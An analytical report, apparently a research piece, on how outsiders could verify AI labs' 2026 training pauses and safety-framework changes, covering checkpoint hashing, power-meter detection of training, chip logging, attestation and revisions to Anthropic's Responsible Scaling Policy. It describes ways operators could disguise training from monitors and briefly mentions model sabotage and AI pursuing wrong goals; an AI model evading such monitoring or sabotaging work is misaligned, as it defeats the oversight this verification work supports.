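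Altman and Brockman cite the September pause as a safety decision that put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, made without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. That may be fair, but OpenAI lost 11 days. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, writes that OpenAI "delayed training" in September, next to the news of Anthropic's delay, which makes the two easy to confuse. OpenAI's was a short stop after a security failure and had been over for two months, while Anthropic postponed work it had not begun, and for longer.

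### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His second essay describes what Anthropic has done without waiting for others. The biggest step is the pretraining delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

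Smaller-scale pretraining research continues in the meantime, so Anthropic's researchers can still improve their methods for the next model. The January run may therefore turn out better than the November one would have, which would make up for some of the lost time. How much depends on how far the research relies on large runs, and outsiders can't judge that.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model and did not stop a run in progress. "Delayed" is therefore more accurate than "halts", which appeared in a headline reproduced by Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), or "paused", which StanislavKrym used to describe the pretraining. The difference matters for verification because only a halted run leaves a half-trained model and a log that breaks off.

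The scope of the hold on general releases is less clear. According to Freedom Bunker, it covers new frontier models until Anthropic gets better at flagging misuse. Tech Trenches says it covers only "some newer models" and points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Outsiders can at least check whether Anthropic is holding back releases by watching which models it puts on general sale.

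Amodei presents these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. In his essay, he writes that Anthropic hopes to "formalize" them over time. This makes it hard to say what would count as breaking them. If Anthropic started pretraining on 4 January with its security work half finished, it could say it was satisfied with its progress, and nobody outside the company could show otherwise.

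thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out that safe AI was impossible, which is his condition for stopping altogether. The condition for ending the six-week delay has the same weakness. Amodei could fix it by publishing, before January, the tests that the new security must pass.

### The 14-day waiting period

The 14-day wait that Anthropic announced on 30 November applies to each model that advances the frontier. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors, and to give people time to study a new model before it contributes. The law that Amodei wants would let a qualified agency extend the longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

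It is hard to say when the 14 days start, because training has several stages and a company could reasonably say that a model was finished after any of them. The exemption for safety research is also hard to apply. For example, work on monitoring a model more efficiently might count as safety research and also make the next model better. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge whether a project is exempt, but Tech Trenches objects that his essay doesn't say whether anyone checks the 14 days or publishes a log of which jobs used the model.

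*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) suggests that a company file a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights, and changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. The company could use the checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after it filed the hash. The filing date would show when the count of days began, and the auditor would never have to hold the weights.

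Suppose a company files a hash on 1 March under a 14-day rule and begins general internal use on 15 March. An auditor could compute the hash of the model that staff are using and compare it with the filed one. A match would prove that the model existed in that exact form by 1 March. If the company had kept training it until 10 March, the hashes would differ, and the 14 days would have to start again.

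However, a hash can't show that nobody used the checkpoint during the wait, which is harder to prove. To check that, the auditor would need the usage logs and some assurance that they were complete. The method would still leave a dated record outside the company, which Anthropic's current rule doesn't require.

annawang would let the company keep training a checkpoint's own weights during the wait. A rule that also blocked training of the next checkpoint would give developers a reason to save fewer of them for testing. annawang would begin with a wait of 10 days and possibly increase it to 90, since some problems in more capable models take longer to appear.

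Even a perfectly documented waiting period might not slow progress much. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) put Amodei's idea into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day version delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. This reason is convincing even without the exact figures, which depend on speculative assumptions about how AI would speed up its own development.

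In his September essay, Amodei hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two. On Gould and Bostock's figures, even the legally required wait he wants would add only about four months. The voluntary wait is just two weeks, so it achieves little and Anthropic gives up little by adopting it, which makes it weak evidence of how worried the company is. It could still be useful if evaluators find something in that time that they would otherwise have found too late.

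### The baseline problem

Measuring a delay requires a start date and an end date, but for Anthropic's pretraining delay outsiders have only the names of two months. A delay "from November to January" could have lasted anywhere from about 5 to 13 weeks. The phrase "at least six weeks" rules out the shortest of these, but outsiders still don't know which day Anthropic is counting from.

A safety decision delays training by the time between the date it would have started without that decision and the date it actually started. The original schedule alone wouldn't establish the first date, because training can slip for other reasons. Suppose a company planned to begin on 10 November and actually begins on 5 January, 56 days later. If its data would not have been ready until 15 December anyway, the data accounts for 35 of those days and the safety decision for only 21. The company could truthfully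 announce an eight-week delay, and say that it used the time for security, when its safety decision had delayed training by three weeks.

Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic disclosed in its S-1, filed on 26 October, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". Because Anthropic filed before the planned start in November, it probably didn't miss the date first and think of a good reason afterwards. However, the schedule could already have been slipping in October.

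The reason stated in the S-1 was to protect the model's weights from theft, and the later essay adds the quality of the model's alignment. Anthropic may have widened the work during November, or its lawyers may have preferred the narrower description. A record should keep both versions with their dates, because the later one is easier to find and will tend to replace the earlier one.

A company could solve much of the baseline problem by giving its training schedule to an outsider before it has any delay to announce. The outsider could be an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, and who could record each change to the schedule. Schedules for several runs would be better than one, because the evaluator could then see how late the company's runs usually start. If the last four had each started about six weeks late, another six-week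 delay would need no special explanation.

A law could also help document a pause. According to Diario TI, Amodei wants companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, not only at release. If a law made companies date these assessments and file them with an agency, there would be an outside record of when each training run began. Showing a delay also requires the planned start date, which would still have to come from the company.

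OpenAI has published a series of perplexity scores for its models that might serve as a rough baseline. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the scores in the post that thezvi discusses and proposed perplexity as a measure that companies could share. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token (a word or part of a word) as if it were choosing evenly among eight. If a company published dated scores and they improved steadily, a sudden gap might point to a delay.

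But a gap in the series would prove little. According to thezvi, scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress in that period came from later stages of training. An outsider using these scores to look for pauses would have seen a very long one while OpenAI's models were improving quickly. For the same reason, the scores would not show a pause in reinforcement learning, the stage OpenAI stopped in August and September. Scores also depend on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens, which makes it difficult to compare companies.

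### What the share price shows about cost

Anthropic's shares rose $14.57 (15.9%) on 30 November to close at $106.45. Investors who thought the delay would badly hurt the company would have had reason to sell. Tech Trenches concludes that the market "did not read six weeks as a cost". If so, the delay is weaker evidence that the company was worried.

But investors had other reasons to buy that day. MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading. Funds that track those indexes have to buy a company's shares when it joins, whatever they think of its plans. Tech Trenches puts the morning's rise at about 7%, so more than half of the day's gain came later. Heavy buying by index funds towards the close could explain that, but investors may also have taken a few hours to digest the essay.

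Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay in its S-1, so investors could have taken it into account before the shares began trading on 19 November. In that case, the price on 30 November already included the delay's cost. The essay as a whole was new that day, including its proposal for laws that would slow every frontier company. Investors might have welcomed that proposal even if they disliked the delay, because a rule that also binds rivals would protect Anthropic's position.

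Economists usually estimate an announcement's effect by comparing a share's movement with the movement expected from its past behaviour, but Anthropic's shares had traded for less than two weeks. They had opened at $111.50 on their first day and fallen about 18%, to $91.88, by the close before the essay. Large movements were therefore normal for this share, and even after the rise it was below its opening price.

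So we can't tell from the rise how much the delay hurt Anthropic, and we couldn't have told from a fall either. The direct effects are that Anthropic made poorer use of computing power it had paid for and will start a future model later. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is about half of it. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

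Customers would not notice the delay yet, because a model that starts pretraining in January would not be ready to sell until later. Any visible setback to Anthropic will be in how far its next model trails rival models at release, but a weak model or a strong competitor could produce the same gap.

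## Could outsiders confirm a training pause without trusting the company?

For every training pause of 2026, the only evidence that training stopped is the company's own word. Outsiders could in principle check the chips instead, since a large run needs many of them. But companies rarely switch chips off when a run stops, and usually give them other work. To confirm a pause, an outsider would have to show that the chips aren't being used for training, which means accounting for nearly all of them.

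### What a training run looks like

In a large training run, many thousands of specialised chips work on one model for months. Each chip computes its share of a training step, and then the chips exchange results before any of them can begin the next. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how power use drops by roughly 30% about once a second, while the chips communicate, and then rises again. Averaged over minutes, power use is high and steady. The exchanges also create far more traffic between chips than serving customers does.

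People outside the site can see much less. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts (MW), enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. These data centres have unusually large cooling equipment for the size of the building. A 1 MW data centre is harder to identify because it uses the same sort of chillers as a hospital or hotel. Electricity records are even less specific, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw a constant load.

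Epoch AI, a research group, combines satellite images with permits and company documents to catalogue the largest AI data centres and estimate their power. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the catalogue covers sites housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the chips to an owner. Companies also rent chips to one another, so a chip's owner may not be the company training on it. Outsiders also can't tell what a site's chips are computing from an estimate of how much power it can draw.

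### Why total power use reveals little

Suppose a run needs 5 × 10²⁶ operations and uses 100,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

5 × 10²⁶ / (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days

If the company has a million similar chips, the run uses a tenth of them. At 10 MW for every 10,000 chips, it draws about 100 MW of the fleet's 1,000 MW. Stopping the run and leaving its chips idle would cut total power by a tenth. But idle chips are expensive, so the company would probably use them to serve customers. In Kimpson and colleagues' model, serving draws less power on average than training, so the total might fall by only a few per cent. An ordinary change in customer demand could hide a drop that small, or cause one while the run continued.

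A large fleet also makes it easier to break a promise quickly. With 350,000 chips, the same run would take about 41 days if the chips worked together just as efficiently. A company that had announced a six-week delay could therefore complete the run during the delay, using about a third of its fleet.

### Listening for the rhythm of training

A power meter can detect training's one-second rhythm even when total power use doesn't show whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers. Serving has no regular rhythm because requests start and finish at different times. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data centre whose operator claimed to be serving customers but was training a model. Their method detected at least 96% of the training runs from five minutes of readings taken at least twice a second, with a false alarm rate of 1%. An outsider could clamp the meter onto the incoming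 power cable and secure it against tampering, without trusting the operator's chips or software.

An operator can disguise the rhythm, but this usually makes training less efficient. The most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but a full day of readings still exposed 87% of the disguised runs. In a small experiment, disguised training needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. These figures are promising, but the power readings were all simulated, and the researchers have not yet tested the detection method on a real multi-chip facility. The method would also flag some innocent work that has a regular cycle.

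The pauses of 2026 would be hard to confirm with such a meter. Anthropic's delay lets smaller-scale pretraining research continue, and the meter would detect those runs too. Telling a large run from a small one requires an estimate of the total computation used, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that total energy puts only a weak limit on that estimate if the operator is trying to cheat. A meter is therefore better suited to confirming that a site is doing no training than to confirming that it is doing no large runs. OpenAI's pauses covered reinforcement learning, much of which resembles serving users because the model is generating text, so the rhythm of training might be harder to detect.

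### Chip logs and inspectors

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that chips record evidence of what they were doing. At random moments, firmware (software built into the chip) would briefly freeze the chip and copy the part of the model's weights in its memory. The company would store the copy, and the chip would record the copy's hash, the kind of fingerprint annawang suggested filing for checkpoints. The company would also keep a transcript of each training run, with the data, settings and intermediate copies of the weights.

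An inspector would then choose chips at random from a register of who owns them, check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the recorded hashes. The company would have to produce a transcript of the training that accounts for every hash. To test a transcript, the two sides would rerun short segments of the training on a small, isolated cluster that both trust, and check whether the resulting weights were approximately the same. The inspector would not need to see the company's data or weights.

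The number of chips to inspect depends on the size of the run. Suppose the 100,000-chip run continued in secret for 30 days. Shavit's examples assume that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, at random times, so about 95% of the chips in the run would have saved at least one. A chip picked from the fleet of a million has a 10% chance of having taken part, and so a 9.5% chance of holding evidence. The chance that *s* inspected chips all miss the run is:

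(1 − 0.10 × 0.95)ˢ = 0.905ˢ

For 24 chips this is about 9%, so inspecting 24 chips out of a million would expose the run 91% of the time. Catching a secret run on only 1,000 chips with the same confidence would take about 2,500 inspections.

The biggest unsolved problem in Shavit's design is how to detect forged transcripts reliably, because existing tests are rules of thumb that researchers have repeatedly defeated. A complete pause would largely avoid this problem, because a model's weights stay fixed while it serves customers but change at every step of training. If the company registered its finished models before the pause, every snapshot from a serving chip should match one of them. Snapshots from secret training, including reinforcement learning, would not. Verifiers would still need transcripts for any training that the pause allowed, such as Anthropic's smaller-scale research.

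The design needs chips with secure firmware, a chipmaker willing to install the logging, a reliable register of chips and physical access for inspectors. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Some chips do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit would exempt a portion of them until there is a good way to tell that work from training. For a pause, the exempt portion would have to be too small to carry out the forbidden training run.

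Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor the whole world for training runs of 10²⁵ operations, compared with the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. He assumed there were 10 million chips, about half the number Epoch now counts, so the same threshold would need roughly twice as many inspections today, though monitoring one company's chips would need far fewer.

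### Reports from the chip and taps on the network

Some AI chips can already produce a signed record of the software they are running, a feature called remote attestation. During a pause, each chip could show that it had loaded a registered model and an approved program for serving it, so routine checks would not require a visit. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, describes the main drawbacks. An outsider has to trust the chip's designer and how it manages its cryptographic keys. The technology also gives limited protection against a sophisticated attacker with physical access to the chips, and a company has that access to its own machines. According to the report, current versions are also generally unsuitable for training or serving the largest models.

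*Beyond Training* (2026), which rates methods for governing AI systems in use, is more optimistic. It rates attested serving, which proves that a particular model produced a particular output, as "near-term". It suggests that companies could comply with a legal requirement within two or three years by adapting existing infrastructure, but finds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents any such service. Attested serving is also easier than confirming a pause, which requires accounting for chips that send no reports. If 900,000 of a million chips sent perfect reports, the other 100,000 could still carry out the entire run in the example above.

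Monitoring the traffic between machines depends less on trusting the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes network taps, devices vetted by both sides that would intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the work the company had declared. Constant heavy traffic among 100,000 chips, for example, would contradict a company's claim that they were serving customers. Engineers could add some versions of the taps to existing data centres, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware beside the chips. Researchers also still have to work out how to use the traffic to show that a cluster ran only the declared work.

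*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The method is not meant to show whether the declared work follows the rules, so that would need a separate check.

A simpler option is to limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips, so the chips can still serve customers but can't easily train a large model together. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such a limit. Inspecting the connections may be easier than interpreting the traffic over them. But the company would have to accept slower connections during the pause, and the limit would become less effective as developers learn to train with less communication.

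### Proofs of which model produced an answer

Cryptography could remove the need for outsiders to trust the hardware. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model generated a reply. The company running the model publishes a fingerprint of its weights, then attaches a proof to each reply (Infobae, *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió*, 2026). Anyone with the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights, and the check fails if a different model wrote the reply.

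Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 chip could generate proofs for about 110 tokens a second, and checking the proof of a 1,024-token request took about 17 seconds on ordinary processors. Generating the proofs used about 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model. That is still a big improvement on the best comparable methods, which *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described in February as thousands of times slower than running the model.

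FlashProve is not yet ready for everyday use. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, far less than many real conversations. It also proves the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and doesn't choose words at random. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, citing TechCrunch, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other lab currently plans to deploy it.

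Occasional checks might be practical even when proving a reply takes 72 times as much chip time as generating it. If outsiders picked one reply in every thousand at random and the company had to prove it, the proofs would add only about 7% to the chip time spent on serving. These checks would be good evidence that customers were getting the model that evaluators had tested, but poor evidence of a pause, because they wouldn't cover chips doing other work.

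Proofs about training are much less advanced. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measures the resources needed to prove claims about running models, light fine-tuning and small-scale training, all much smaller in scale than a training run on 100,000 chips. The workshop report lists proving how much computing a training run used among directions for future research. Such a proof would also cover only a run that the company disclosed, so to confirm a pause, outsiders would still need to know that the company hadn't started another.

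### How near are these methods to use?

According to most surveys of the field, human inspectors will be ready to verify a pause before the technical methods are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that many of the ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centres could often replace them. Seven of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include on-site inspectors.

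Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: features built into chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The researchers consider whistleblower programmes ready to implement, though how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. They expect a determined cheat could get around the technical methods until research and infrastructure improve substantially.

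Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thought verification at data centres could be possible within a few years, given a serious effort. The May 2026 workshop report described many of the methods as not yet ready for use at scale, but becoming more feasible with recent advances. In June, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposed a system that engineers could quickly fit to existing data centres, without waiting years for new chips to replace old ones.

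The cost of a complete system is less clear. Shavit's figure of 232 inspectors and FlashProve's figure of 72 to 94 times the chip time each cover only one part. Someone would also have to design and build the sensors, tamper-proof server cases and trusted clusters that Baker and colleagues list. Shavit expects running costs to grow in line with the amount of computing, and notes that companies would accept a 1% overhead far more readily than a 20% one.

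Most of this research is designed for rival states that may cheat using skilled hackers and secret data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state works hard to conceal it. Checking is easier when a company announces a pause and wants the public to believe it. The company can declare its sites, register its models and let inspectors choose which chips to check, or it can let an embedded evaluator read the training schedule directly. Baker and colleagues suggest piloting the technical methods through voluntary commitments by companies. A delay like Anthropic's would be a good opportunity to try a power meter on a real data centre.

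## How can outsiders tell that safeguards or evaluations have changed?

A company can change how much risk it accepts without stopping any chips, by rewriting its safety framework, changing how it tests its models, or adjusting its safeguards. Outsiders can follow changes to a framework closely because its text is public. They can compare test results only if someone records how the tests were run, and they can't see some of the most important safeguards.

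### Comparing versions of a framework

Outsiders can keep a dated copy of every version of a company's policy, compare each with the one before, and label every changed clause as stricter, looser, vaguer or moved. A vaguer clause leaves more room for argument about whether the company has broken it. A moved clause may be only a goal in its new document. Because a missing clause may have moved, anyone who finds one missing should search the company's other documents before concluding that it has been dropped.

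Anthropic makes changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy fairly easy to track. Its website keeps old versions of the policy and, for some versions, a redline, which is a copy with the changes marked. At the start of July 2026, the site listed redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, by far the largest revision. Text-comparison software doesn't help much with version 3.0 either, because nearly every line is new, so a reader has to take each duty in version 2.2 and look for whatever replaced it.

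Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It had revised the policy eight times by July 2026, when version 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) took effect. Five of those revisions came in 2026. The table labels some of the main changes. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is one of Anthropic's sets of safeguards, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

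| Version | Effective | Change | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, with a promise to pause if safeguards fall behind | — |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Interval for full testing grows from three months to six | Looser |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | A reasoned case that a model is far from a threshold replaces fixed tests | Vaguer |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Stricter |
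| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Protection against state-backed thieves becomes a recommendation to the whole industry | Moved and looser |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Second way to cross the threshold for automated AI research | Stricter |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
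| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made each redaction | Stricter |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees, not all regular-clearance staff | Looser |

Version 3.3 gets a mixed label because its new threshold is harder to cross in one way and easier in another. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help a team backed by experts make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. In version 3.3, the model has to be able to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit, but the weapon only has to be about as destructive as COVID-19.

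Outsiders can also usefully record whether a company had missed a rule before loosening it. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months, and Anthropic explained that rushing made the testing worse. The reason is sensible and a three-day delay is trivial, but if a company often relaxes rules soon after missing them, its framework mostly describes what it already does and does little to constrain it.

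Companies' own summaries are a good guide to the changes, but they can be incomplete. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and listed cyberattacks as a capability to investigate. The table of thresholds in version 3.0 has no row for radiological weapons, nuclear weapons or cyberattacks, and Anthropic (2026) doesn't mention their absence in its post explaining the rewrite. Anthropic may have moved these clauses to another document, such as its Frontier Compliance Framework.

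### What version 3.0 dropped

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for its next models. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) turned the promise into specific duties. If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic could provide neither that nor an equivalent stopgap, it would delete the model's weights and pause the training of any equally or more capable model until the security was in place. Anthropic expected to delete weights rarely, if ever, because it thought stopgaps would nearly always be available.

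Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced these duties with two lists for each capability threshold. One contains Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

For automated AI research, Anthropic plans to fund ambitious security projects, keep central logs of its AI development and have AI search them for signs of trouble, assess its models' alignment, and publish risk reports. The industry-wide recommendation is that a developer should make a strong argument that stealing its model wouldn't make even attackers backed by leading states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It should make a similar argument about its own employees, including the chief executive. Because Anthropic's plans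 list work to do rather than results to achieve, it could complete them all without meeting the recommendation.

Some of the plans are in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes the roadmap's contents as public goals that it will grade itself on, not hard commitments.

### Anthropic's argument and the critics' answer

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective-action problem, in which no company acting alone can secure the result they all want. It argues that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If one company pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

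Anthropic also gave more practical reasons. Telling whether a model had crossed a threshold was much harder than it had expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. The results of a long laboratory trial were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Governments had not responded as Anthropic hoped, and some safeguards may be beyond any one company. RAND, a research organisation, judged that its highest security level for model weights was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

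In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that version 3.0 abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic had made a similar case itself in a footnote to version 1.0, where it warned of a "race to the bottom" and rejected the idea that other companies' dangerous models could make its own acceptable.

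Comparing the versions also shows that Anthropic's policy already accounted for reckless rivals before version 3.0. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The collective-action argument therefore justifies an exception the policy already had, but doesn't explain why Anthropic removed the rule itself.

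The practical reasons explain more. It makes little sense to promise security that nobody can build, or to tie a pause to a threshold that nobody can identify. But the original pause was meant for a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous, or can't protect it. Anthropic has to argue that pausing while its rivals continue would do more harm than good, and whether that is true depends on how close and how careless those rivals are.

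### Commitments that depend on competitors

An appendix to version 3.4 contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of them can require a delay, and they apply only to what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has that argument, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If competitors have or will soon have such models, and there is strong evidence that all of them can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it does.

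The remaining commitment applies when a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Nothing in the appendix requires a delay in the case that worries Anthropic most, in which rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic does write that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to keep its safeguards unless it could point to a reckless rival, whereas version 3.4 requires it to delay only if it can show that its rivals are far behind or that all of them are careful.

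Outsiders would also struggle to tell when these commitments apply. Anthropic itself expects to lack the information in many cases and to rely on its best judgement. For example, the condition that it has a significant lead stops applying when Anthropic no longer believes it has one. If Anthropic wrote a dated estimate of its lead before each major training decision, outsiders would have something to check later.

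### The threshold for automated AI research

The wording of the threshold for automated AI research determines when these commitments start to apply and when Anthropic must have outsiders review a heavily redacted risk report. Anthropic changed this wording three times between February and July 2026, including in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | What crosses the threshold |
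|---|---|
| 2.2 | Lower threshold: AI can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Upper threshold: the effective compute of the world's best model grows as much in one year as in two average years from 2018 to 2024, or Anthropic projects that it will |
| 3.0 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost; or progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automation, and the trend could lead to more acceleration |
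| 3.4 | As in 3.1, except that progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI helped significantly, and more acceleration must seem likely |

Effective compute combines the amount of computing used for training with how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024, the amount of computing grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms multiplied effective compute by another 2.8 a year, and improvements after pretraining multiplied it by another 3. Together, these give about 35-fold growth a year. Fitting two years of progress into one squares that figure, so effective compute would grow 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold, in a year, which Anthropic rounds to 1,000.

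The table below applies the wordings to invented cases to make them easier to compare. In the table, a pace of 1 is average yearly progress from 2018 to 2024, and no earlier sustained pace was faster.

| Invented case | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do all of an entry-level researcher's work; the pace is 1, with or without AI | Lower threshold only | No | No | No |
| The pace rises to 2 entirely because of extra chips | Upper threshold, read literally | No | No | No |
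| The pace is 1, but would be 0.5 without AI | Not the upper threshold | No | Arguably | No |
| AI could replace all research staff at three times the cost; the pace is still 1 | Lower threshold only | Only if AI could raise the pace to 2 | Yes | Yes |
| The pace rises to 2 because AI automates research, and more acceleration seems likely | Upper threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The biggest loosening was version 3.0's removal of the lower threshold. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before that version took effect, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic removed the threshold because a model was about to cross it. Part of the associated duty also survived. Under version 2.2, if a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to make a written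 case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's risk reports cover the danger of sabotage by its models.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy shows why readers should check the text as well as the company's description of it. Anthropic's website describes the changes as minor and says they don't significantly alter the policy's substance, but the policy's changelog lists "some substantive changes" to this threshold. The ability to replace the whole research staff became enough on its own to meet the threshold, which made it easier to cross.

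Version 3.4 made the threshold harder to cross again. Anthropic had considered the third case in the table, in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much. It decided that this case shouldn't count, because the steady trend might well continue and the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. This definition is reasonable, but a company in this situation already depends on AI for half of its progress and might need stronger safeguards even if the overall pace hasn't changed.

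The wording of Anthropic's threshold does not show whether the company has crossed it, but Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy by November.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing one only if its risk was high or lower.

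The April 2025 version kept only the High and Critical levels. It removed persuasion from the capabilities that OpenAI formally tracks and made AI self-improvement its own category. OpenAI also added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

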